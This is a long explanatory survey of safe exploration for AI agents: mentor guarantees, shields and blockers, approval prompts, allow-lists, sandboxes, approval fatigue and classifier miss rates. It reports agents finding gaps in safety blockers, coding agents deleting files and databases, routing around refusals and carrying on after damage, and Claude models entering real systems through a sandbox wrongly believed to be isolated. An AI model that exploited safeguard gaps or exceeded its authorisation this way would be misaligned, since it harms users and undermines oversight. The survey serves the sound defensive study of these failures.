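In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to play the video game *CoinRun* on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on 1,000 levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent had learned to run right, and it jumped over the coin on the way. It could ask for help from a second agent that had trained on the new levels.

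Trinh and colleagues first had the agent ask whenever it was unsure which action to take. This always improved its score, but the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in an unusual place. Asking at random clearly beat the methods based on the agent's uncertainty, and a standard anomaly detector did only about as well as random asking. The researchers suspect that random asking did better because some of its questions come early in a level, before the agent has gone wrong.

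They then trained two programs on the test levels themselves to see how well an agent could choose when to ask. Both far outperformed every other method. The program that saw the game screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The program that saw only the first agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges. The first agent had probably never learned to represent the coin, because it could win every training level without doing so. If so, a distance computed from that representation would make a level with a misplaced coin look familiar.

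The problem extends beyond one game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back, using more than 2,600 policies trained across 19 environments. The agents did not interact with the expert during training. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a policy trained under the test conditions. In both studies the expert was a program and the researchers measured reward, so neither shows how often asking too late would have caused irreparable harm.

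### What each guarantee asks of the mentor

| Result | The mentor must | The agent must start with | The agent achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Follow a policy on the agent's list, and not cause the catastrophe | Models that include the true world | At least the mentor's reward, eventually |
| Cohen and colleagues | Follow a policy on the agent's list | The list | Events rare under the mentor stay rare |
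| Kosoy | Never enter a trap, and sometimes act optimally | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | Nearly the best possible reward |
| Plaut and colleagues | Follow a fixed policy that is simple enough to learn, with answers that carry over to similar situations | The class of policies and exact distances | Nearly the mentor's reward |

A guarantee that an agent will do as well as its mentor is only reassuring if the mentor does well. Suppose the mentor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step. Over a million steps, the mentor's chance of avoiding one is about 0.005%, so even an agent that is certain to cause a catastrophe has a regret of only 0.00005, and the guarantee is worthless. Plaut and colleagues accept this, and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

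A mentor's rare mistake can leave the agent free to repeat it often. Kosoy's agent treats an action as safe if the mentor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. If the mentor accidentally steers the robot towards the stairs once in 1,000 times, and every remaining hypothesis allows for this, the agent may steer towards the stairs as often as it likes. Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers only the first time an event happens, so once the mentor has driven across a wet landing without harm, the theorem gives no assurance that the agent won't do the same.

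Local generalization assumes that the mentor makes no isolated mistakes. If L is 1, a mentor's answer for a spot 1 cm (0.01 m) away is at most 1 percentage point more dangerous here than the right answer. A tired mentor who once says "forward" beside the stairs breaks this condition, and an agent that relies on the condition may reuse that answer nearby.

*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulates bad experts on a problem where mistakes are recoverable. One expert provided an outcome of the best action with some probability and otherwise an outcome of a random worse one. In the worst case, its data did not help the learner, which still reached zero regret, but much more slowly. An adversarial expert that was rarely honest did more damage. It convinced the learner that it was in a different world, which raised regret above that of a learner with no expert. When the adversarial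 expert was honest often enough, the learner worked out the truth, but a learner facing a trap might not survive long enough to do so.

### Trusting what a person does

Unlike a veto, these guarantees don't require the mentor to recognise danger. Suppose a particular sequence of ten routine commands would wreck a warehouse's control system, and at each point the mentor has a 1 in 20 chance of giving the next command in the sequence. The mentor would then complete it about once in 10 trillion attempts. An agent might look for the sequence if it raised the agent's reward, and a supervisor with a veto would see only ten routine commands. Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers this case, because wrecking the system would be unprecedented whether or not anyone foresaw it.

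However, the agent can put the mentor in situations the mentor would never have reached alone. If the agent has already given nine of the ten commands when it asks for help, the mentor has a 1 in 20 chance of finishing the sequence. Kosoy's conditions exclude this by requiring the mentor to be safe in every state, including states only the agent would create, which few people could promise.

The opposite problem also occurs. A warehouse worker may see at once that a robot is about to tip over but be unable to drive it safely by remote control. That worker's veto would be more useful than their demonstration, so it would be a mistake for the agent to ask them to take the controls.

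## How errors in prior knowledge lead to unsafe actions

Prior knowledge can contain very different errors, such as a tired mentor's wrong answer, a braking distance measured on the wrong floor or a mislabelled frame of *Road Runner*, but they lead to harm in similar ways. Small errors can add up over a long run. An agent can find the one dangerous action its safeguards miss. A mistake can go uncorrected because nothing tests it, and knowledge that was once right can go out of date.

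### Small errors that add up

Suppose a model predicts that the delivery robot has no chance of falling at any step, when the true chance is 0.1% per step. This error is small for a single step, but over 500 steps the robot's chance of falling is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, while the model still predicts zero.

The general limit depends on the total variation distance, η, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real environment assign to any set of next states after the same action in the same state. Two runs of the same policy, one in the model and one in reality, can have their random outcomes matched so that, while they are in the same state, the chance that they separate at the next step is at most η. The chance that they separate within H steps is then at most Hη. If they stay together, both fail or neither does, so the failure probabilities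 in the model and in reality differ by at most Hη.

With η = 0.001 and H = 500, the bound Hη allows an error of 0.5, so a model that predicts a 1% risk of failure is compatible with a true risk of up to 51%. The tighter bound, 1 − (1 − η)^H, gives the 39 percentage points in the example, but Hη is simpler and the two are almost equal when Hη is small.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use this argument to bound the reward an agent loses when its shield comes from an imperfect model. For runs without a fixed length, they replace H with a bound on the expected time until the agent has either failed or become permanently safe. Their general formula for this bound is N/p^N, where N is the number of combinations of environment state and safety-rule state, and p is the smallest transition probability. With N = 10 and p = 0.1, the bound is 100 billion steps. Most real tasks would finish far sooner,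 so the formula alone is too loose to be useful to a designer.

People's mistakes accumulate too. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) gives a bound on violations during training that depends on how often the supervisor acts wrongly, fails to intervene and takes over. Suppose the robot proposes a bad action at 2% of steps. The supervisor misses 5% of these and takes over for the rest, but does the wrong thing in 1% of takeovers. Bad actions then happen at about 0.12% of steps, or about 0.6 times on average in a run of 500 steps.

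### Agents that find the gap

Suppose a blocker wrongly permits each dangerous proposal with probability 0.001, and its mistakes are independent. If an agent makes 1,000 distinct dangerous proposals, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. To bring this below 1%, the blocker's error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

If the proposals are so similar that the blocker gets either all of them right or all of them wrong, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 pass, and otherwise none do. The average number of false permissions is still one, the same as if the blocker's errors were independent.

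An agent that learns from reward can do worse than either calculation suggests, because it does not choose its proposals at random. If the blocker lets through a dangerous action that earns a high reward and does not end the run, the agent will repeat it. The agent may also find the gap much faster if reward increases as it gets closer, because it doesn't have to test 1,000 candidates one by one. If each trial let it discard half of the remaining candidates, ten trials would be enough. A blocker's error rate on random proposals is therefore a poor guide to its performance against this agent, as the *Road Runner* experiment showed.

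The crossroads task from Brorholt and colleagues is a simple case where an agent can earn more by exploiting a gap in its shield, because the dangerous road has a higher reward than the safe one. Agents whose shields' lookahead was too short had unsafe episodes exactly as often as agents with no shield, and earned the same average reward. The agent needed little searching to find the gap because there were only two roads, but the result shows that a shield can be useless if it misses the one danger that brings a higher reward.

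### Why mistakes go uncorrected

A false prohibition prevents the agent from collecting the evidence that would correct it. In another of Brorholt and colleagues' tasks, a simulated ant had to get around a predator to reach a goal. One version of their shield used point estimates and initially treated every possible outcome of an untried move as equally likely. In the run they mapped, the ant almost never left the area around its starting point, probably because most moves away from it looked too dangerous to try.

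When prior knowledge wrongly permits an action, the agent collects data by taking it, but most of that data can be reassuring. An action with a 1% chance of disaster each time has a 37% chance of going well 100 times in a row. Someone watching those 100 successes would have good reason to trust the action more and might relax other precautions.

In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) accept that some catastrophes will happen once and try to prevent repeats. When an agent takes a catastrophic action, it adds the state and action to a table, and the shield blocks that combination from then on. Several agents can share the table. If there are 50 such combinations and 100 robots, sharing limits the total to at most 50 catastrophes, as long as each update reaches every robot before its next action. With separate tables, the robots could cause up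 to 5,000. In a simple test environment, the method led to fewer catastrophic actions and earned more reward than the standard algorithm it extends.

The table works only if the agent can tell which action was to blame. Suppose a robot enters a corridor from which every route leads to the stairs. The mistake was entering the corridor, so recording only the last step before the fall would not help. Shperberg and colleagues assume that a signal identifies the action to blame, and suggest that accident investigators or a simulator could supply this signal. The states must also be discrete, so that the same one can recur. A learned classifier could extend the record to similar states, but it might permit some of the recorded mistakes again.

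### Knowledge that goes out of date

Suppose the robot has crossed a carpeted landing 10,000 times without slipping. The building's owner then replaces the carpet with tiles, and the chance of a slip rises to 5%. After 100 more crossings and five slips, the robot's overall estimate of the risk is 5/10,100, or about 0.05%. This is a hundredth of the true risk, because the many crossings on carpet outweigh the few on tiles.

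If the robot used only its last 100 crossings, it would estimate the new risk correctly. But it would have been less certain of the risk before the change, since 100 crossings without a slip are consistent with a risk of up to 3.6%. A designer therefore has to choose between precise estimates and fast adaptation.

Safety rules can go out of date too. According to *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025), an ordinary shield has to be recomputed from scratch when the safety requirement changes, and the delay could be fatal. *AutoSpec* (2026) describes a similar problem for agents built on language models. Experts write fixed safety rules, but which behaviour is safe changes as developers update the models, tools and prompts.

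*AutoSpec* revises the rules using past runs labelled safe or unsafe. It finds safe runs that the rules flagged and unsafe runs that they missed, then searches for rule changes that fix both kinds of error. This can correct false permissions as well as false prohibitions, but correcting a false permission first requires an example of the unsafe behaviour, from an accident, a near miss or a simulator.

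### Experiments with deliberate mistakes

Some recent methods still assume that people make no mistakes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers safety constraints from people's comparisons of behaviours, and assumes that those comparisons are consistent and free of noise.

*TraCeS* (2025) tests what happens without that assumption. Its method learns a constraint from labels that mark stretches of behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable. In one experiment, a program generated the labels and flipped each with a probability of up to 20%. Two simulated walking robots, Ant and Hopper, had to obey a speed limit, while AntRun and CarRun had to stay between boundaries. The table shows the average cost of the final policies. A cost above 25 breaks the constraint.

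| Task | No wrong labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

The paper's description of the method as robust to moderate noise is fair for three of the tasks, but not for Hopper, which exceeded the cost limit at every level of noise. At 20% noise, Hopper's average cost was almost twice the limit. Results also varied widely between training runs. Hopper's standard deviation at 20% noise was 55.2, so some policies must have been much worse than the average.

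Wrong labels also made some agents too cautious. AntRun's reward fell from 494 to 310 as the noise rose to 20%. *TraCeS* attributes this to the method's use of the average logarithm of the predicted probability that a run is acceptable, which penalises predictions that vary. Predictions of 100% and 60%, for example, are equivalent to 77%, below their ordinary average of 80%. Noisy labels make the predictions vary more, so the constraint becomes harder to satisfy. This penalty offers less protection against a person who always mislabels the same danger, because the predictions could then be consistent and wrong.

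The quality of a fallback policy can matter even more. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) compared safety policies from different training runs. With one, the agent made no mistakes in three runs of exploration, but with the worst it made more than 25. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over. The switching rule had detected the danger too late for the policy to recover.

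An agent can also carry out its fallback actions badly. *SafeExplorer* (2026) added random noise to every action of a simulated half-cheetah robot, including its recovery actions. The robot fell 164 times on average without noise, 182 times at a noise level of 0.05, 388 times at 0.10 and 1,659 times at 0.20, where the noise was about as large as the recovery actions. The ordinary actions were noisy too, so the experiment does not show how many of the extra falls came from failed recoveries.

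Tests of flawed advice have mostly measured task success, and neither of the two experiments described here counted unsafe actions. *Q-OIL* (2026) used programs of four quality levels to correct simulated robot arms. The weakest programs succeeded at the tasks only 42% to 58% of the time. Most learning methods did well with perfect corrections and worse as quality fell, while the paper's own method was affected least. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a rule telling the agent to go up whenever it was on a ladder made learning significantly worse, even though the rule seemed harmless and the environment contained no threats.

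### Safety rules written by language models

Language models can write safety rules much faster than people, but their rules can be too narrow or too broad. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a model wrote rules to stop a simulated self-driving car from breaking traffic laws. One rule enforced a speed limit of 30 km/h only in the fast lane, so the car could still speed in the other lanes.

GPT-5 made similar mistakes in *AIR* (2026), which tested the model's rules without correcting them by hand. The rules worked well overall, but one for household robots checked for a metal fork in a microwave and could miss other dangerous objects. Another warned that a microwave might cause a fire, which was too vague to identify a dangerous action and led to more false alarms. GPT-5 also proposed impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. An agent that relied on such a repair might take a risky action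 it could not undo.

*Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) found that models tended to tighten numerical limits and add conditions that the system's specification did not support. The resulting rules look safer but forbid normal operation. Requiring the rules to follow a formal grammar made them easier for computers to read but did not make them correct. The paper recommends checking every new or tighter limit against the specification, even when the model's explanation sounds convincing.

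### Checking the model while the agent runs

A safety proof that depends on a model is only as reliable as the model, so a designer can check the model continuously. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a method by Fulton and Platzer (2018) that uses two monitors. The controller monitor checks that the proof covers each action, and the model monitor checks that the model allows what happens next. As long as both checks pass, the proof applies to the real system.

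The robot's designer expected braking to slow it by between 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second every second. If it brakes from 1 metre per second, its speed after a tenth of a second should be between 0.75 and 0.85 metres per second. On the polished floor it is 0.90, so the model monitor detects the error almost at once. But if the robot first brakes 40 cm from the stairs, it has about 30 cm left by then and needs 40 cm to stop. If it had first tested its brakes in the middle of the corridor, the same check would have prevented the fall.

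The check therefore needs an observation that reveals the error while the agent can still avoid harm, and a sensor accurate enough to detect it. The agent also needs something safe to do once its model has failed. If the model leaves out a possible outcome, an accident may be the first sign of the error. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) warns that a shielded agent may break its safety rule when its model's structure differs from the real environment's.

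Errors in probabilities take longer to detect, because one surprising outcome may be bad luck. If the model gives a 1% chance of a slip and the true chance is 5%, the robot will slip about five times in 100 crossings. Under the model, the chance of five or more slips is only 0.3%, so five slips are good reason to reject it. Waiting for this evidence is acceptable if slips are harmless, but not if each one makes the robot fall down the stairs.

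An agent can also start with several models, permit only actions that are safe in all of them, and discard models whose predictions fail. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes this approach and suggests planning experiments to tell the models apart. The robot could drive as if every floor were polished until a brake test ruled that out. But if the true model isn't in the initial set, the agent may discard every model or keep a wrong one that happens to fit so far.

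In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), an engineer proves safety for a range of possible values, such as braking rates. Software then uses observations to narrow the range while the agent runs, without a new proof. The safety rule cannot change. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* allows the rule to change, for example when a robot discovers new obstacles, but only to another rule in a set specified in advance. Neither method protects the agent from a kind of hazard that its designers left out.

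### Checking advice against experience

An agent can also check advice against its own experience. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026), an agent can ask a language model which action to take. It follows the answer only if, by its own estimates, the lowest plausible value of the suggested action is at most ε below the highest plausible value of any action.

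Suppose ε is 1 and the highest plausible value of any action is 6.5. The agent may follow advice to take an action worth at least 6, but not one that might be worth only 4. With little experience, the agent's estimates are so imprecise that it must reject almost all advice. As they become more precise, it can accept more good advice.

The experiments used two simple navigation tasks, with two small language models as advisers. An agent that always asked for advice and followed it did significantly worse than one that never asked. The selective agent asked about 80 times instead of 3,400. On one task it earned slightly more (about 0.03) than the agent that never asked, and on the other, asking selectively made no measurable difference.

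The gain seems to come mainly from asking less often. When Shihab and colleagues let another agent ask the same number of questions, all of them early, it did about as well. Turning off the check on advice made no measurable difference to reward. The experiment supports using poor advice sparingly, but gives little evidence that the check catches bad advice.

A more basic problem is that this check can block the exploration that advice is meant to license. If the robot has never tried the ramp, the ramp's lowest plausible value may be that of a fall, so the check rejects any advice to take it. The advice can then help only with actions the robot already understands fairly well.

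Other methods learn how useful an adviser is from the rewards that follow its advice. Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2021) report in *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* that their algorithms for games with several agents are robust to poor advisers. That is useful when bad advice loses the agent a few points, but an agent cannot safely learn this way that its adviser is unreliable about traps, because it would have to fall into them.

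A designer can more safely measure how often an adviser approves traps by showing the adviser actions already known to be dangerous and making sure that none takes effect. In 100 such tests, an adviser who approves 10% of traps will usually approve between 4 and 16 of them, while one who approves 20% will usually approve between 12 and 28. These ranges overlap, so a borderline case needs more tests. The tests must also resemble the traps the agent will propose, which is difficult if nobody knows what those are.

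### Combining sources with independent errors

Two imperfect safeguards can be much better than one if they make different mistakes. The reviewer in the earlier example approves 90% of 950 safe actions, each worth 10, and 10% of 50 traps, each of which loses 1,000. The table below shows what happens when a second reviewer with the same error rates must also approve each action. In every row with a second reviewer, the two reviewers' mistakes about safe actions are independent, and only the overlap in the traps they miss changes.

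| Second reviewer | Safe actions approved | Traps approved | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 855 | 5 | 3,550 |
| Misses traps independently | 769.5 | 0.5 | 7,195 |
| Misses half of the traps the first misses | 769.5 | 2.5 | 5,195 |
| Misses all of the traps the first misses | 769.5 | 5 | 2,695 |

If the two reviewers make independent errors, adding the second doubles the total gain. If both miss exactly the same traps, adding the second makes the result worse, because it blocks additional safe actions but no additional dangerous ones.

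Independent errors also make it much harder for an agent to find a gap in both blockers. If two blockers each independently miss 0.1% of dangerous proposals, one in a million gets past both. The chance that at least one of 1,000 independent dangerous proposals gets past both is then about 0.1%, compared with 63% for one blocker. If the two blockers have the same gaps, the chance remains 63%.

Several opinions can easily share an error. Shihab and colleagues warn that a language model asked the same question repeatedly tends to make the same mistake, so ten answers from one model are not ten independent reviews. People can share blind spots too. In the *GAINS* experiments, one method trained on human interventions did badly at inserting a USB plug, probably in part because objects blocked the operator's view. A second operator watching from the same angle would probably have missed the same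 mistakes.

Safeguards that depend on different information are more likely to fail at different times. A shield computed from a floor plan and a supervisor who uses the same plan will both miss a staircase that is not on it. A sensor that detects drops in front of the wheels could still stop the robot if it is moving slowly enough to brake in time.

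## Approval prompts and sandboxes for software agents

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands on someone's computer, usually with that person's privileges. A program called the harness carries out the actions the model requests, and it can ask the user for approval first. The agent explores whenever it runs a command whose effects it cannot fully predict, such as installing an unfamiliar package. People license these actions with approval prompts, lists of allowed commands and sandboxes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 asked for approval during a task, 14 let users write rules and 16 let them limit where the agent could act.

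### Approving one command at a time

An approval prompt shows the user a proposed command and waits for a yes or no. This gives the user a veto, like the ones in the Atari experiments, but the user's job is harder. In *Pong*, the person could see the paddle and had a fixed definition of catastrophe, whereas a developer has to work out what a line of text will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever instructions the file contains.

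Whether a command is dangerous also depends on what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a user who asked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project). The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Refusing a coding agent's request has a less definite effect than blocking a move in a game, where a safe action replaced the dangerous one. The agent treats the refusal as information and looks for another way to finish the task, which is often what the user wants. But one developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and took another route. The developer could not tell whether the new route respected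 the refusals.

### Lists of allowed commands

An allow rule lets the harness run any command that matches a pattern without asking the user. The list of rules specifies a safe set, but unlike SafeOpt's, this set has no limit on how fast safety can change between similar entries. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because an unquoted tilde stands for that directory. Since two commands that differ only by a pair of quotation marks can have completely different effects, the safety of one is no evidence about the safety of the other.

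Patterns also match only the text of a command, not its effect. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" allows anything a Python program can do, including deleting files. Such rules are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of its command-line tool had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, but does not specify whether these are percentages of all users or of those with rules. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority inside OpenAI had such Python rules, and that one person had permanently allowed a command that starts another agent with its safeguards off.

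A user may add a rule just because the prompts have become annoying, without testing whether it is safe. Wang and colleagues point out that clicking "always allow" keeps widening the agent's permissions, and that no product they examined had a principled way to narrow them again.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox restricts the files and network connections a command can reach. Whoever sets it up asserts that nothing the agent does within those limits can cause serious harm, so the agent can explore freely there. This can remove most of the need for approval prompts. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed an approval decision.

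An agent can still do harm inside a sandbox if the sandbox contains something valuable. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents deleting project files inside a sandbox and leaking passwords they could access there. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to settings that let the agent write to it during development work. The boundary can also be missing, as in some tests of AI models that their designers wrongly believed were sealed off.

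A sandbox can also be too strict, for example by blocking the programs that test a project's code. Many harnesses then offer to run the failed command outside the sandbox. According to Zhong and colleagues, users tend to turn the sandbox off after enough of these offers.

### Approval fatigue

A long task can produce dozens or hundreds of prompts, most of them for harmless commands. The people answering them gradually stop paying attention, a problem developers call approval fatigue.

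Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests, allowing more than one answer. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But their caution varied with the risk. About 77% checked more carefully when a request would change or delete something or raise the agent's privileges, and 82% were more willing to approve requests in an isolated environment.

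Developers who check an agent's code carefully may still neglect to check its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, so knowing of incidents may not be what makes people careless.

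Some people avoid prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends this mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines.

Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants. A blocker trained on those approvals would learn to allow whatever people approve when they are tired.

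### A test with planted commands

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic directly measured how often people approve something dangerous. Surveys cannot show this, because people don't notice what they have missed.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

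The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a language model classifies actions and blocks those it judges dangerous, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing at random.

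The people added very little to the classifier. They stopped 13.6% of all the commands, but only 6 (5%) of the 116 that the classifier missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than a developer working on a live system. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

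Its data from real use also favor auto mode. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users can choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### What a high approval rate shows

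Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. A high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they do not approve everything, although they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

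Suppose an agent proposes 5,000 commands, five of them dangerous. At the rates in the August study, people stop an average of 0.68 dangerous commands (5 × 0.136), and the classifier stops an average of 4.45 (5 × 0.89). The table also uses the 97% approval rate for people and the classifier's 0.4% false-block rate, which Anthropic measured in March on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents.

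| Reviewer | Commands approved | Dangerous commands stopped | Dangerous commands approved | Chance that an approved command is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 0 | 5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Person | 4,850 | 0.68 | 4.32 | about 1 in 1,120 |
| Classifier | 4,976 | 4.45 | 0.55 | about 1 in 9,000 |

The classifier approves more commands than people do, yet stops more than six times as many dangerous ones. People refuse 150 commands, but on average fewer than one of these is dangerous. They approve safe and dangerous commands at similar rates, so their approval does little to justify a risky action. After answering 50 prompts, they stop an average of only 0.25 of the five dangerous commands. These rates come from different groups of people and tasks, so the table is only a rough guide.

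OpenAI's automatic reviewer shows the same pattern. It approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox, but in a synthetic test it refused 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Good and bad reviewers can therefore both have high approval rates, and only tests with known dangerous actions can distinguish them.

### Why the classifier's results differ

Anthropic's own tests of auto mode gave several miss rates, depending on the kind of danger.

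| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, August | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, March | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, March | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, August | 7% |

The 17% is based on only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history on a shared server.

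Anthropic also accepted some misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. The classifier's first stage missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A second, more careful stage reconsiders everything the first one blocks. With both stages, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of the 52.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. They attribute the gap between this and Anthropic's 17% to the different tasks. A command to wipe a drive is suspicious in almost any session, but in an ambiguous task the classifier has to guess a limit the user never stated.

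The average miss rate therefore depends heavily on how many of the dangerous actions are ambiguous. If the classifier misses 11% of clear dangers and 81% of ambiguous ones, it misses 18% overall when 10% of dangerous actions are ambiguous, and 46% when half are. Careful users have an advantage in ambiguous cases because they know what they meant. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviewed every action carefully.

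### Easier questions for people

People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. Their task was easier than spotting one dangerous command in a long coding session, because they had only 18 prompts to answer, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted.

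For a second group, a language model approved eight actions automatically and referred ten to the participant, including all seven unwanted ones. This achieved little because participants still made the final decision, and they approved 46% of the unwanted actions. Claude Code's classifier itself blocks the action, so its accuracy does not depend on the user's attention in the same way.

A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories of action, which were spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked the fewest unwanted actions, about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was working. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when prompted. They saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, so fewer prompts did not make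 them more careful. Yan assigned some later participants only to this group, which makes the comparison less reliable than a fully randomised one.

### Damaged files and the value of undo

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed incidents, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing that it caused harm.

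Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. A few cases involved both. Flaws in the harness contributed to 218 cases and mistakes by the model to 168, so more attentive users would address only part of the problem.

These reports cannot show how often agents damage files, because few people report an uneventful session. They are more useful for showing what happens after a mistake. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, the user could not fully recover what was lost. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

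If users could undo more mistakes, fewer actions would need a license. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent can see which files changed and restore them to an earlier state. The user can judge the actual changes at the end instead of predicting the effects of each command.

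In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded as often as those without it and interrupted the user less.

Undo cannot make a leaked password secret again, so YoloFS still has to ask for approval before an agent reads sensitive files. Undo also cannot recall an email or restore a database on another company's server, so those actions need a safeguard that works before they take effect.

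## AI tests wrongly described as isolated

A sandbox can license free exploration only if it is actually isolated. In cybersecurity tests disclosed between July and September 2026, Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models then entered the systems of real organisations. The false statement implied that they were free to attack any system they could reach, because it would be part of the exercise and attacking it would harm nobody.

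The models had already been trained. They explored only in the sense that a coding agent does and were not learning by trial and error, so the case provides little evidence about how a reinforcement learning agent explores.

### Seven runs that reached real systems

Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models ran without the usual filters against cyberattacks, because the aim was to measure what they could do. Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where the models could look.

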